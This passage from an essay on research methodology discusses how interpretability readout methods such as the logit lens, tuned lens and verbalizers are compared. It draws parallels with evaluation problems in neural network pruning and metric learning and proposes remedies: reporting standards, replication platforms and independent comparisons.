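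Two lenses are sometimes nearly the same method, as the tuned lens and the logit lens are in the early layers of the model that Gurnee and colleagues examined, so their agreement there adds little evidence. A word's absence from every lens's output is also weak evidence that the hidden state doesn't represent it, because none of these lenses can list a word of several tokens.

Two verbalizers may share errors because they learned from the same LatentQA data, or because they guess the same answer from the same preserved text. A lens has no general knowledge to guess from, so agreement between the J-lens and a verbalizer should be stronger evidence than agreement between the J-lens and the R-lens. But the J-lens and a verbalizer still aren't fully independent. Nanda expects the J-lens and natural language autoencoders to be correlated because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding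 space, though he counts their agreement as some support for each. A successful intervention, or a direction computed from average activations without using the vocabulary, would be a more independent check.

Nanda's argument for variety therefore holds for some pairs of methods and fails for others. Finding out which requires comparing the methods directly, by running both on the same activations, with known answers, and counting how often they are wrong together.

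### Pruning and metric learning: two parallels from 2020

Two older areas of machine learning faced similar complaints in 2020. The first is pruning, which makes a neural network smaller by removing some of its parameters. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers. More than a quarter did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. Dozens of the methods were never included in a later paper's comparisons.

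The papers' results were also hard to combine. The 81 papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most common pairing of the two appeared in only 22 papers. Papers even reported different amounts of computation for the same unpruned network. For AlexNet, a well-known image network, three papers gave figures ranging from 371 million to 1,500 million operations.

Blalock and colleagues pruned more than 800 networks under controlled conditions and found no clear winner among the methods. Methods that compare weights across the whole network were more accurate for a given size, while those that prune each layer separately were more accurate for a given theoretical speed. Retraining the starting network with a different learning rate could create a gap between two methods that had looked equal. In one case, accuracy was 88% or 61% depending on the random seed. Many methods could still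 shrink a network with little loss of accuracy and beat removing weights at random.

The second area is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together, for uses such as image search. Researchers had used the same datasets and scores for years, and many reported that new training objectives, called losses, improved on a 2006 loss by more than 100%. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested losses from 2006 to 2019 on a single network, tuned each one with the same procedure and averaged ten runs. The table shows, for some of these losses, the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour was of the right class.

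| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (network not trained for the task) | | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

The contrastive loss from 2006 performed best on the bird dataset. On the car and product datasets, the best newer loss beat it by less than 5% in relative terms. Some of the apparent progress had come from better networks or from tuning on the test data. Much of the rest came from weak baselines, because a 2016 paper had run the old losses with poor settings and most later researchers copied its low scores instead of running the losses themselves.

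Evidence from metric learning also supports the worry about settling on the wrong target. One of the field's standard scores is perfect whenever the nearest image is correct, even if the next nine are wrong. On another, untrained networks scored more than 70% on the products dataset.

Neither review solved the problem. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found that pruning researchers still had to work out what counts as a fair comparison. Blalock and colleagues had released a testing library called ShrinkBench, but *Evaluation Metrics for DNNs Compression* (2023) describes several such libraries and adds another. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025), which ranks its own method first, reports that pruning methods still have no unified evaluation format.

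Larger comparisons were slow to appear. *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 methods in 645 pruning runs. No method was best in every case, but simple ones that remove the smallest weights usually ranked in the top five.

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six pruning methods on one language model, and again the best method depended on whether they measured accuracy or perplexity. They also trained a small model from scratch instead of pruning. When this model received as much text as the whole pruning process had used, including the training of the original model, it was more accurate than the pruned model in three of eight comparisons and within 1.5 percentage points of it in the other five. Like the text-only baseline for verbalizers, this comparison shows how much the methods add.

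The 2020 study became a standard cautionary example in metric learning. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses it to illustrate the consequences of bad evaluation. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024), which introduces a new loss, follows the 2020 protocol and reruns several rivals, but leaves testing all recent losses to others.

Research on readout methods shares some problems with both pruning and metric learning. As in pruning, people who fit a J-lens use different settings from one another. They often reuse the same tasks, as metric-learning researchers do, but this doesn't make their comparisons fair. Old, simple methods also do well here, as they do in those areas. The logit lens did in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' test. At least some of the other reported gains would probably shrink under controlled testing.

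Two differences weaken the parallel with pruning. First, anyone can check whether a pruned network still classifies images correctly, but nobody has a verified account of what an ordinary model represents, so even a careful comparison of readouts would be less decisive. Second, researchers had been pruning networks since the late 1980s by the time Blalock and colleagues counted the missing comparisons. The logit lens dates from 2020, and broad tests of its successors were appearing by late 2026, so the lag for readout methods may be much shorter.

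### What might help

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results, corrections and unfinished experiments, and others could comment on them at any time. The community would use these discussions to develop guidelines for good experiments, and would revise them as the field changes. The platform would also record which claims depend on which evidence, and warn people who follow a claim when a result it depends on fails.

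This would suit some cases in readout research. AlignmentResearch withdrew a set of badly trained tuned lenses, and a record of dependencies could have alerted everyone who had used them as a baseline. Someone might also have repeated the text-only control that Bauer and colleagues ran only once.

The platform's weak point is its incentives. Contributors would build a public record of reviews and replications, as programmers do on GitHub, and could show it to employers. That works only if employers care, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet gathered the users the platform needs. Someone would also still have to run the comparisons it stores, and people already discuss results on existing forums. ShrinkBench's history suggests that a good tool can become one option among many without ending the confusion.

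Guidelines would be easier to adopt if they were short. Lan and colleagues point to biology, where a 2001 standard sets the minimum that researchers must report about gene-activity experiments. A version for lenses could require papers to report the layers and positions read, the texts used for fitting, and whether a success at any layer counts. Papers could still use different scores, but readers would be able to tell. Reporting rules would also restrict researchers much less than a rule about which score to maximise, which should matter to people who worry that standards stifle new ideas.

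Someone still has to run the comparisons, but coding agents are making this easier. Nanda reports that an agent reproduced the J-lens fairly well from the paper, though he recommends checking such work. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had Claude tune the readouts they compared. Training a verbalizer is still expensive, but agents can do much of the tedious work that researchers have had little reason to do for a rival's method.

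The history of pruning also suggests that comparisons should be run by people whose own methods are not being compared. Blalock and colleagues could name only two pruning papers that had arguably controlled for all the main confounding factors, and neither introduced a new method. Funders and conferences that want reliable comparisons of readouts could therefore pay for and publish studies by such people. An organisation called Second Look Research already aims to replicate interpretability and AI safety work in this way.
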